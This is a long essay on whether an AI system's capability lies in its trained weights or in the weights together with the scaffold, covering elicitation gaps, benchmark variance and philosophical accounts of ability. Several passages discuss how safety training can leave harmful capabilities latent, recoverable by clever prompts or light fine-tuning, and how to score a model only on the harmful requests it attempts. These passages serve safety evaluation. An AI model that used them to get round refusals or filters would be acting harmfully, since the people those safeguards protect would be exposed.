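# Whether AI Capability Belongs to the Model's Weights or to the Whole Scaffolded System

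## What counts as the model and what counts as the scaffold

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training sets the network's weights, a long list of numbers that usually stay fixed afterward. Hardly anyone uses the weights on their own. Software around them prepares the input, runs the searches and commands specified in the output, stores notes, and calls the network again, sometimes hundreds of times for one task. This software, with its prompts and tools, is called the scaffold, or harness. Researchers disagree about whether the ability to do a task belongs to the weights alone or to the weights and the scaffold together.

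Suppose a laboratory tests a model on a set of programming tasks in January, and it solves 20% of them. In July an outside engineer publishes a better scaffold, with a new file editor and a routine that runs the project's tests after every change. With this scaffold, the same weights solve 55% of the tasks. One view is that capability rose in July, because nobody had a system in January that could solve more than 20%. Another is that the weights could do this all along and the January test underestimated them. Forecasts of AI progress depend on which view is right, and so does whether a safety test from January is still valid in July.

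A gap of that size is realistic. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites a public leaderboard of software-repair tasks on which GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% in one scaffold and 12% in another.

### From the core function outward

The core of any such system is a function that takes a list of tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word, and returns a score for every token that could come next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it returns 100,000 scores. The weights and the architecture (the plan for how the network combines them) define this function completely.

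Every test of a model uses at least a minimal scaffold, because the core function takes tokens rather than text and returns only scores. To produce a written reply, other code has to convert the question into tokens, use the scores to choose a token, add it to the list, run the function again, and convert the result back into text. Some tests only compare the scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D" after a multiple-choice question, but they still need a tokenizer and a way to lay out the question.

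The layers below run from the one nearest the core function to the one farthest out.

| Layer | What it takes in | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Text | Cuts text into tokens, and turns output tokens back into text | The developer, before training |
| Sampling procedure | Scores for the next token | Converts scores to probabilities and picks a token | The tester, within limits the developer sets |
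| System prompt | Standing instructions | Places them ahead of the task | The developer and the maker of the product |
| User prompt | The task | Wraps the task in a template | The tester or user |
| Carried-over reasoning | Working that the model wrote at earlier steps | Puts it back into the next input | The company's server and the scaffold's author |
| Context management | The history of the run | Keeps, shortens or drops parts so that the input fits | The scaffold's author, sometimes the server |
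| Tools | A structured request in the model's output | Runs a command or search and returns the result | The scaffold's author and the user |
| Control loop | Each output of the model | Calls the model again, or stops | The scaffold's author |
| Repeated attempts with selection | Several finished attempts | Picks one by a test, a vote or a grader | The tester or the scaffold's author |
| Other models | A subtask, a draft or a question | Return plans, advice, search results or summaries | The scaffold's author, sometimes the server |

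The tokenizer is the strongest candidate to count as part of the model, since the developer trains the weights to work with it. But it still affects comparisons between models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, that model's tokenizer produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than the tokenizers of models older than Claude Opus 4.7, so a limit of one million tokens holds nearly a quarter less text.

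Sampling usually gives token i a probability of exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. A temperature close to zero makes the top-scoring token almost certain, and higher values spread the choice more widely. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, each worded the prompt differently and had default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1.0. Differences in prompt and temperature mattered little on this test. When Epoch AI varied both for the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

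The outer layers matter more when a task takes many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moves GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the scaffold does at each step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions, a note on file permissions, the current folder and the user's request. The model returns either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool request, such as a command to list the files. Codex runs the requested command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Because the prompt grows with each pass, it would eventually overflow the context window, the maximum number of tokens one call can handle. To prevent this, Codex replaces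 the history with a shorter version once the prompt passes a set threshold.

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Anything it "remembers" at step 40 is there because the scaffold put it back into the input. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that long-run coherence and recovery from errors are properties of the scaffold. That may go too far, since they grant that a better model makes fewer errors to recover from, but the scaffold does determine what information the model has to work with. In *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test of agents that can load stored instruction files known as skills, the scaffold puts only the skills' names and descriptions into the context at the start of a session. The model selects among them, but the scaffold has already determined which folders to scan and how many descriptions fit.

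Repeated attempts alone can produce a jump like the one in July. If each task has a 20% chance of success on any one try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^k, which is 59% for four tries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this measure pass@k. But a score of 20% could also mean that the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case extra tries add nothing. Pass@k also counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs some way to tell which attempt that is.

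When a scaffold includes other models, it is no longer obvious which model's weights are being tested. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model layer plus a harness. The model layer can contain several models, with the harness choosing which one acts. Combining models is already an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe an advisor tool that lets the model carrying out a task consult another model. Claude Fable 5.2 can advise any model that the tool supports for carrying out tasks, so a weak model can get help from a much stronger one.

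Definitions of "scaffold" vary. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, applies "scaffolding" to code built around a language model and excludes changes to the model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the loop, as distinct from the scaffold. Many others use the two words interchangeably. The broad sense of "scaffold", everything outside the weights that shapes a run, suits the question of capability best because it assigns every layer to either the model or the scaffold. Under this definition, fine-tuning produces new weights, and changing the prompt produces a new scaffold. The line is partly a convention, and it does no harm to count a layer as part of the model if it never varies between tests, as with most tokenizers.

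### What a commercial interface hides

A tester who has downloaded the weights can inspect and set all of these layers. Most testing of the strongest models goes through a company's interface, where the tester controls only some of the layers.

A model's provider may control part of the prompt. In OpenAI's interface, Bolin explains, the client software supplies the tools and instructions, while OpenAI's server writes the system message and sets the order in which the model receives all three. The provider may also restrict sampling. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists only two temperature options for that model, 1.0 or unset, and no support for top_k, a setting that restricts the choice to the k highest-scoring tokens. Anthropic tells developers to omit the sampling settings for the later Fable 5.2.

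Reasoning is harder still to observe. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the scaffold sends it back at later steps. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, along with an encrypted copy of the full text for the client to pass back unchanged. Anthropic added in documentation from October 2025 that a different model from the one under test writes the summary. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to an earlier model, the interface removes Fable's reasoning from the input, by default without notice. OpenAI's tool for shortening a long history also returns an encrypted item. A tester can therefore log every request and still not know exactly which tokens the core function received.

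Even a model with open weights can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran the same open models through various hosting companies and got different scores, partly because some hosts cut answers short or allowed less output than they advertised. In one case, a routing service failed to pass on the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

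Something like the reverse of the invented case happened in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude had got worse at programming, although its weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the products around the model, and reports that the underlying interface and the servers running the model were unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it added a system-prompt line limiting the length of replies, which was associated with a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic's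 own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

### Performance and the two units of capability

To distinguish these cases, let P(w, s, b) be the performance of weights w in scaffold s at inference budget b, for a fixed set of tasks and a fixed grading method. Performance can be the share of tasks solved. The inference budget is the amount of tokens, time, attempts or money a run may use after training. The rule for choosing among attempts is part of s. Helper models are also part of s, but the tokens they use count toward b. In the Claude Code episode, the first change reduced b and the other two altered s.

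Zhang and colleagues use a similar notation, B(M, H), for the score of a model in a harness. The separate term for budget is useful because a new scaffold often uses a larger budget. If the July scaffold used ten times as many tokens as the January one, part of the gain may come from the extra tokens, and the only way to measure how much is to run the old scaffold at the new budget.

System capability is P(w, s, b) for the scaffold in use. By this definition, capability in the invented case rose from 20% in January to 55% in July.

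Weights capability is the highest performance that the weights reach in any scaffold from a stated set S, at a stated budget:

C(w, S, b) = the maximum of P(w, s, b) over all s in S.

S is the set of admissible scaffolds, meaning those that do not themselves supply the solution. If the July scaffold belongs to S and fits within the budget, then on this definition C was already at least 55% in January, before anyone had written that scaffold, and did not rise in July.

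Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap, C(w, S, b) − P(w, s, b), is the difference between that best performance and the best found so far. In January the gap was at least 35 points.

Weights capability is undefined until someone specifies S and b. If S contained every possible program, it would include one that holds the answer key and ignores the model, so C would be 100% for any weights, even random ones. If S contained only the January scaffold, C would be 20% and the two definitions would agree. An unlimited budget could also make C uninformative, because a program that picks tokens at random would, with a perfect checker, eventually find a solution to every task the checker can grade. Finding a particular 50-token solution this way, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would take about 10^250 attempts on average,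 which no realistic budget allows. Anyone who claims that a model "can" do a task, in the weights sense, is therefore assuming some S and b, usually without stating them.

Even with them stated, C is hard to measure. Nobody can try every scaffold in a large set, so the true performance of the best one found so far is only a lower bound on C, and the elicitation gap may be larger than it looks. But if repeated runs of one setup can differ by several points, as Epoch AI saw on GPQA-Diamond, then the top score among fifty scaffolds is probably somewhat too high because of luck. The usual remedy is to choose the scaffold on one batch of tasks and report its score on another.

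## The case for locating capability in the weights

The weights view treats capability much like what philosophers call a disposition, a standing property such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Packed in foam, it would survive a fall, but it would be just as brittle. Philosophers call the foam a mask because it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. On the weights view, a bad prompt or a missing tool can similarly hide an ability the model already has, and a better scaffold can reveal it.

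People also keep abilities that they currently have no way to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general (or generic) ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she cannot serve in her current situation. On the weights view, the model that solved 20% of its programming tasks in January likewise had the general ability to solve 55% of them, but it lacked the equipment until July.

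The comparison is imperfect, because the player has served many times before and nobody had ever seen these weights solve 55% of the tasks. The claim about January is supported by the fact that the weights did not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes narrow abilities, which someone has purely because of their internal constitution, from wide abilities, which depend on their surroundings too. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities. The January and July weights are exact duplicates, so any narrow ability present in July was present in January. That is hard to dispute, but a defender of the weights view still needs a reason to call solving the tasks a narrow ability of the weights rather than a wide one that includes the scaffold.

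### Competence and performance

The case for locating capability in the weights can draw on a distinction from cognitive science. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, the knowledge underlying a capacity, from performance, what a person does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know the grammar but have run out of working memory. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines.

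Psychologists who study infants rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern, but they also have poor control of their hands, so this is weak evidence that they don't expect things to fall. When researchers instead showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They knew that unsupported objects fall, but had no good way to show it through how they handled toys.

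Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence for language models without mentioning knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can lower performance without affecting competence.

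A model may fail a test because the test adds a demand to the task. Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model can favor the grammatical sentence without being good at answering questions about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can track another person's false belief: a model that cannot reply in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability.

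Limited computation can also keep a model from showing a capability. An experimental model called Huginn refines its internal state in repeated passes before it answers. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes, Huginn favored "jars" as the missing word. After more passes, it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". Only the number of passes differed, since the weights and the question were the same.

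The last kind of obstacle is inside the network. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that a network could already contain a general method for adding while memorized answers still interfered with its results on new problems. This may be the most direct evidence for the weights view, because the researchers found the method by examining the network, before its test scores fully reflected it. But it fits badly with defining weights capability as the best score in any admissible scaffold. Further training removed the interference, and training produces new weights, so competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense can apparently exist where no scaffold would bring it out.

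Sometimes the dispute is about which of a test's demands are separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet, and when scores fell, they concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. The interpreter only removes an obstacle if counting is separate from reasoning by analogy in an unfamiliar alphabet, but it supplies part of the ability if counting is part of that reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf would decide this by asking whether the failure arises in the parts of the model that produce its successes or somewhere else, which test scores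 alone cannot show.

One risk is that someone determined to credit a model with an ability can blame every failure on an obstacle. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is right that one failure rarely overturns a well-supported claim of ability, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rightly adds that a supposed limit on performance needs independent evidence. A general remark that the prompt could have been better is not such evidence, but the Huginn result is, because the researchers relaxed the limit and the answer changed.

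### When a model counts as able

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, turn these ideas into a definition and a testing procedure. They identify the model with its core function and treat everything else, even the tokenizer and the sampling procedure, as "background conditions."

Most people who test models, they suggest, already assume something like what philosophers call the orthodox analysis of ability. Applied to models, it runs as follows:

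*A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X.*

This is nearly the same as the definition of weights capability. If r is the success rate that counts as reliable, a model can do X when P(w, s, b) is at least r for some scaffold s in the set S, that is, when C(w, S, b) is at least r. Failure in one scaffold doesn't show that the model can't do X, because it may succeed in another.

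The reliability requirement rules out lucky successes. A program that picks tokens at random, which Harding and Sharadin call UNIFORM, will occasionally produce a right answer, but it has almost no capabilities.

But reliable success can still be a coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries and almost always gets it right. He might have seen these vases before and memorized the labels. Or he might be separating vases in bad condition from vases in good condition, which happens to give the right answer for this batch. Either way, he scores well but cannot detect forgeries. McCoy and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT, an early language model, which owed much of its score on tests of logical inference to simple tricks, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the tricks gave the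 wrong answer, its performance fell. Researchers testing GPT-4's causal reasoning found that it had largely memorized one of the standard datasets.

The orthodox analysis has no means of excluding such cases, or scaffolds that contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition:

*A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.*

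They use "trying to do X" as shorthand for a model whose output meets the "best explained" condition. The phrase does not imply that the model has intentions, and they take no position on whether models are agents.

They also propose a behavioral test for trying. An output is directed at X if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester alters something that does not. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

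Now suppose the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the user asks. The model again answers 57, which is again correct. But it would still answer 57 if 24 replaced 23, so the output fails the first half of the test. In another variation, the prompt tells the model to give a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to give 57. This output fails the second half, because the answer is likely to change even if the tester only replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". Neither answer is evidence that the model can add.

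A model can also try and fail. Suppose a model answers 58 to 23 + 34, however the question is worded, and 59 to 24 + 34. It would pass the test for trying but get both sums wrong.

Taken literally, the two halves of the test are too permissive. A model that multiplied whenever it saw a plus sign would count as trying to add, because it would answer 4 to "2 + 2", change its answer when a 3 replaced one of the 2s, and give the same answer however the tester worded the question. Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to look for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different outputs, such as "2 + 3", where adding gives 5 and multiplying gives 6. The full definition requires the *best* explanation, and finding that takes more than one pair of changes.

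### From the definition to a test

Their evaluation protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what will count as doing X, and generate many test questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every question through the model under those conditions.
4. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, to every output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
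5. Check whether the model reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain. If it does so under any set of conditions, it can do X. If there is no set of conditions under which it does so, it cannot.

Step 4 makes a large difference for models that refuse requests. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for help with something harmful, refuses 900, attempts 100 and succeeds at 80. An ordinary score would be 8%. The protocol gives 80%, which is more relevant to someone worried about a user getting around the refusals. The higher figure could mislead, though, since the model may have attempted only the easy requests. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat the result as less reliable when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

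Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain what safety training does. Developers often adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The adjusted model produces hate speech far less often. But the changes are small, further training easily undoes them, and clever prompts get around them. They conclude that for most capabilities this training changes how often the model tries, but not what it would achieve if it did try.

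A scaffold that gives the model a few solved examples helps partly by getting it to attempt the intended task. One that asks the model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it attempts the task. The metaphor of revealing a hidden ability fits step-by-step reasoning less well than it fits solved examples, because the model performs extra computation that would not otherwise take place. The definition covers both cases, since it requires only that conditions for success exist.

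A content filter can mask a model's ability. Suppose a company runs its model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output, so the company's product cannot produce any. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model lacks the ability specific to that deployment but keeps its generic ability, just as the vase in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* remains fragile in its bubble wrap. The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects to similar accounts of human ability. He argues that if something would stop a person from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to them, then in an ordinary sense they are unable to act. He is right about the ordinary sense, and it is the one that matters to a user of the filtered product. Someone who obtains the weights without the filter has more reason to care about the generic ability.

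Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, because they see no difference in kind between tuning existing weights and training a new network that starts from those weights. Success after fine-tuning is therefore only indirect evidence of what the old weights could do, though it can be good evidence. If a model learns to do X with far less training than it originally received, it probably had most of the ability already. They suggest that the compute used in this extra training could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

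The account also implies that the common practice of giving two models the same prompt can be an unfair way to compare their abilities, because identical conditions may hold one model back more than the other. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) describes two people who can each memorize a shuffled pack of cards, Mary only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only while listening to classical music. If they were tested in silence, both would fail, and if they were tested with heavy metal playing, only Mary would succeed.

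Lakretz and colleagues found that people matched subjects to verbs across nested clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, with its own prompt where that helps. They contrast this with HELM, a large evaluation project that deliberately used the same prompting strategies for all models. A uniform prompt is useful for purposes such as predicting the results a user will get without adapting the prompt, but those results show how the model performs for that user rather than what it is capable of.

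### Showing that a model cannot do something

Under the wording "there is some set of background conditions," one working scaffold is enough to prove that a model can do X. Proving that it can't is very hard, because an untried scaffold might still work even after a thousand have failed. The protocol has this problem too, since testers try *several* sets of conditions in step 2, but the negative verdict in step 5 requires that *no* set would succeed.

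Firestone thinks negative findings can still have value. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This is much better evidence of a real inability than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because the researchers had ruled out the most plausible alternative explanation. Firestone gives a similar example from computer vision. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither blurry vision nor a restricted choice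 of answers could explain this. Firestone concedes that another test might still uncover the ability, but few of the easy explanations are left.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a failed search provides. Suppose testers draw n scaffolds at random from a large pool, and a share q of the pool would work. The chance that they miss every working one is (1 − q)^n. For q = 1% and n = 300 this is about 5%, so 300 failures are good evidence that fewer than one in a hundred scaffolds in the pool would succeed. But a random draw would almost never include a single ingenious scaffold, so the failures do little to rule one out. The scaffold that the outside engineer published in July could be of that sort.

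The best reply is to limit the claim to a stated amount of search effort, measured in working days, tokens or training compute. Testers can then claim that "this team could not get the model to do X in 200 working days", which a finite test can support, rather than that the model cannot do X under any conditions. The claim needs to include who searched and how, because a more skillful team might have managed it in 20. For many decisions the limited claim is also more useful, since an ability that would take centuries to uncover is no practical concern.

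This reply creates a problem for the weights view. Once the engineer publishes the July scaffold, finding it takes an afternoon, so the same effort gets more from the same weights in July than it did in January. An ability limited by effort therefore depends partly on the state of engineering and is no longer purely narrow. A defender can keep both notions by treating C(w, S, b) as the fixed property of the weights and the effort-limited claim as the best available evidence about it. But then the quantity that testers can establish is not the one that the weights view is about.

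### Whether a model can try

Harding and Sharadin's account also adds the idea of trying, which has long caused problems in philosophy. The simplest theory based on trying holds that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. In 1968, Keith Lehrer objected with the case of a man who has a pathological aversion to red candy. The man would succeed if he tried to take a piece from the bowl, but he is unable to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

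If safety training worked perfectly, no prompt would ever lead a model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin raise this case as an objection to their own view. They answer with a refinement from the philosophers Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, who say an agent has an ability only if some action is "practically available" to it and trying that action would bring about the result.

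Kittle argues that this refinement fails for people. On these theories, trying to do something is simply acting, described in a way that leaves open whether the action succeeds. Asking whether someone can try therefore repeats the original question, and "practically available" already relies on the notion of "can" that it is meant to explain. He also points out that it is true that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction, though asteroids do not try to do anything.

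Language models may be an easier case than people. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out. Testers can estimate this probability for a given prompt without a theory of what "can" means, which removes much of the circularity. Harding and Sharadin's notion of trying does not require a mind, since it refers only to a pattern in how outputs change with inputs. But someone still has to decide how probable an action must be, and under which prompts, before it counts as available. Behavioral tests also cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same output for every input. The model whose answers were always one too high might be adding badly, or it might be correctly computing the sum plus one. Harding and Sharadin accept this limit and suggest that researchers may have to examine the model's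 internal workings to tell which explanation is right.

When safety training stops a behavior completely, fine-tuning probably gives the most useful evidence about whether the capability remains. If a little extra training restores the behavior, the weights already held most of what it requires before that extra training, whether or not we say the model "can" do it at that point.

### Why draw the line at the weights

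Even if all this works, it only shows how to define an ability for a model once we have decided what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin call their choice of the core function largely conventional, but defend it as the most principled way to draw the boundary because evaluators commonly vary the scaffolding. They allow that a feature that never varies between tests could count as part of the model. A critic can fairly ask how a convention could settle where capability is located.

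According to a leading theory of the word "can", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, the context of a conversation determines which conditions are relevant. If Jane's bicycle has been stolen, "Jane can ride her bike" may be true when people are discussing her skills and false when they are discussing how she will get home. Some philosophers find it implausible that Jane's abilities should depend on what other people are interested in.

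A defender of the weights view can reply that only the summary depends on anyone's interests. Once the tasks and grading are fixed, the weights have a value of P(w, s, b) for every scaffold and budget, including scaffolds nobody has written. The choice of S and b determines which of these values a speaker means by "can" and does not change them. This seems right, but it favors the weights less than it first appears to, because a scaffold also has a score for each set of weights that could run in it. The existence of these scores therefore does not show that they belong to the weights alone or to the scaffold alone.

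The practical role of the weights does favor locating capability in them. Training produces them, and it is by far the largest computation in a model's history. When a developer releases a model for download, people receive the weights, and the developer cannot take back the copies. A thief would go after the same files. Each copy has the same narrow abilities as the original, whatever filters or usage limits the developer kept on its own servers. Weights also stay the same while the software around them changes, as they did in the Claude Code episode. Anyone deciding whether to release a model, or how closely to guard it, therefore has to consider scaffolds that other people will build later.

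The strength of this argument depends on how hard it is to get a good scaffold. If someone with the weights can download a scaffold or write one in a week, the weights are the scarce part, and it makes sense to credit them with nearly everything the combined system can do. But if the July scaffold took a large team several years to build, someone who stole the weights in January would have had a system that solved 20% of the tasks, and would have needed several more years of work to reach 55%.

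## The case for locating capability in the whole system

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs a program that feeds them tokens and acts on the output. Users, attackers and regulators likewise deal with P(w, s, b), the performance of one particular system, and never with bare weights. They deal with C(w, S, b), the best performance in any admissible scaffold, only if they are running the best scaffold. The system view therefore credits a capability to the combination of weights and scaffold that performs the task.

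### What people use

In 2024, ChatGPT subscribers could ask for a picture and get one. The language model wrote a text request, and a separate image generator, DALL-E, drew the picture. The product could draw even though the language model's weights alone could not, and few subscribers had any reason to care about the difference.

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, gave this product as one example of a trend in which compound AI systems were producing more and more of the best results. They defined a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search index or outside tools. Google's AlphaCode 2, for instance, generated up to a million candidate programs for a contest problem and then filtered them. Zaharia and Khattab's colleagues at Databricks, a data company,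 found that 60% of applications of language models retrieved documents for the model to read, and 30% chained several steps together.

Part of their explanation is that improving the system around a model can raise performance more than training the model further. Suppose the best model solves 30% of contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that takes many samples from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%, and engineers can revise a system much faster than they can train a new model. These figures are hypothetical, but AlphaCode had shown that gains of this kind were possible. Zaharia and colleagues also pointed out that weights contain no information about events after training. And because a model learns from its whole training set, it cannot by itself limit each employee's answers to the files that employee has permission to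 read, so software outside the weights has to enforce those permissions.

A defender of the weights view can accept that an image generator, a search index and a million filtered samples add abilities, since they bring in other programs, new information or a huge inference budget. It would be harder for them to explain a scaffold that changed how much the same model accomplished with the same tools and time limit.

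Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold of this kind on software repairs, with the open-weights Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the main model. Lewis compared two versions of the scaffold, with at most 480 seconds per task on the main benchmark. In the control version, the model received its whole history in time order, and the run ended when the history filled the context window, even if the repair was unfinished. The other version began to shorten old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. It left the four newest results whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, in one run cutting a 26,684-character result to 512 characters. It also responded to signs of a stall, such as the same command failing repeatedly, with a fixed reminder to try something else. A few more rules caught predictable mistakes in commands, and none of these additions required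 an extra call to a model.

| Tasks | Context window, in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with the added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (169 tasks) | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified (169 tasks) | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified (169 tasks) | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro (316 tasks) | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro (316 tasks) | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |
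| FeatureBench (183 tasks) | 47,104 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench (183 tasks) | 262,144 | 5 | 5 |

Lewis ran each task only once per version, but luck is very unlikely to explain the result in the smallest window. In that window, 34 tasks succeeded only with the added rules and 5 succeeded only without them, while random variation would have produced roughly equal counts. In the widest window, the counts were 9 and 10. The same rules, without retuning, also helped three other models in the smallest window. One of them, Devstral, went from solving 22 tasks to solving 53.

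Lewis concludes that the result belongs to the model and harness together, and that evaluators should treat the pair as a single solver. This is surely right about the result, but the table also gives defenders of the weights view a good reply. With a wide window, the plain scaffold solved 102 tasks, far more than the better scaffold solved with the small one. Defenders can say that the small window kept the model from using an ability its weights already had, and that the added rules partly overcame that limit. The rules also increased the number of prompt tokens the model read on SWE-bench Verified in the smallest window from 37.8 million to 80.7 million, mainly because runs with the rules continued after the control runs had stopped. Only FeatureBench suggests that the rules help even when the window has enough space. In the wide window, the average share of required tests that passed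 rose from 24% to 31%, although the number of complete solutions stayed at five.

Other evidence for the system view comes from how particular models perform in particular scaffolds. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three production scaffolds and found that switching scaffolds usually changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. But one scaffold, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Researchers therefore can't rate OpenCode without specifying the model, or fairly compare two models run in it without specifying the scaffold.

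The cost of solving a task also depends on both the model and the scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, compared three scaffolds and two models. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the tokens spent per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A company that can afford only the lower price per repair would say that only the cheaper system can do its work.

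Attackers come closest to caring about C, because they can choose their own scaffold, but they still get only the best performance from the scaffolds they can find, write and pay for, which is again some P(w, s, b). A system can also be less safe than the model inside it. Zaharia and colleagues cite research in which adding a content filter to a chatbot created security risks that the model alone did not have, and that a regulator testing only the model would miss.

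The argument from use is strong if the question is what will happen when a particular product goes on sale. It is weaker if the question is where an ability resides, because a thing can have abilities that nobody is using. To locate an ability in the whole system, proponents need a reason to count something outside the weights as part of what has the ability.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar boundary for decades. Clark and Chalmers's 1998 paper *The Extended Mind* describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in it, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address, and walks there too. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue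 that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same part in his life as a stored memory does in hers.

This argument rests on a rule that Clark later named the parity principle. If we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. Clark and Chalmers use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Imagining a shape turned takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise do by imagining the turn.

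The parity rule applies easily to Lewis's experiment. One network might learn to disregard old tool results, while another relies on the scaffold to shorten them. If disregarding old results is part of what enables the first network to repair software, parity suggests that the scaffold's shortening of them is part of what enables the second system to do so.

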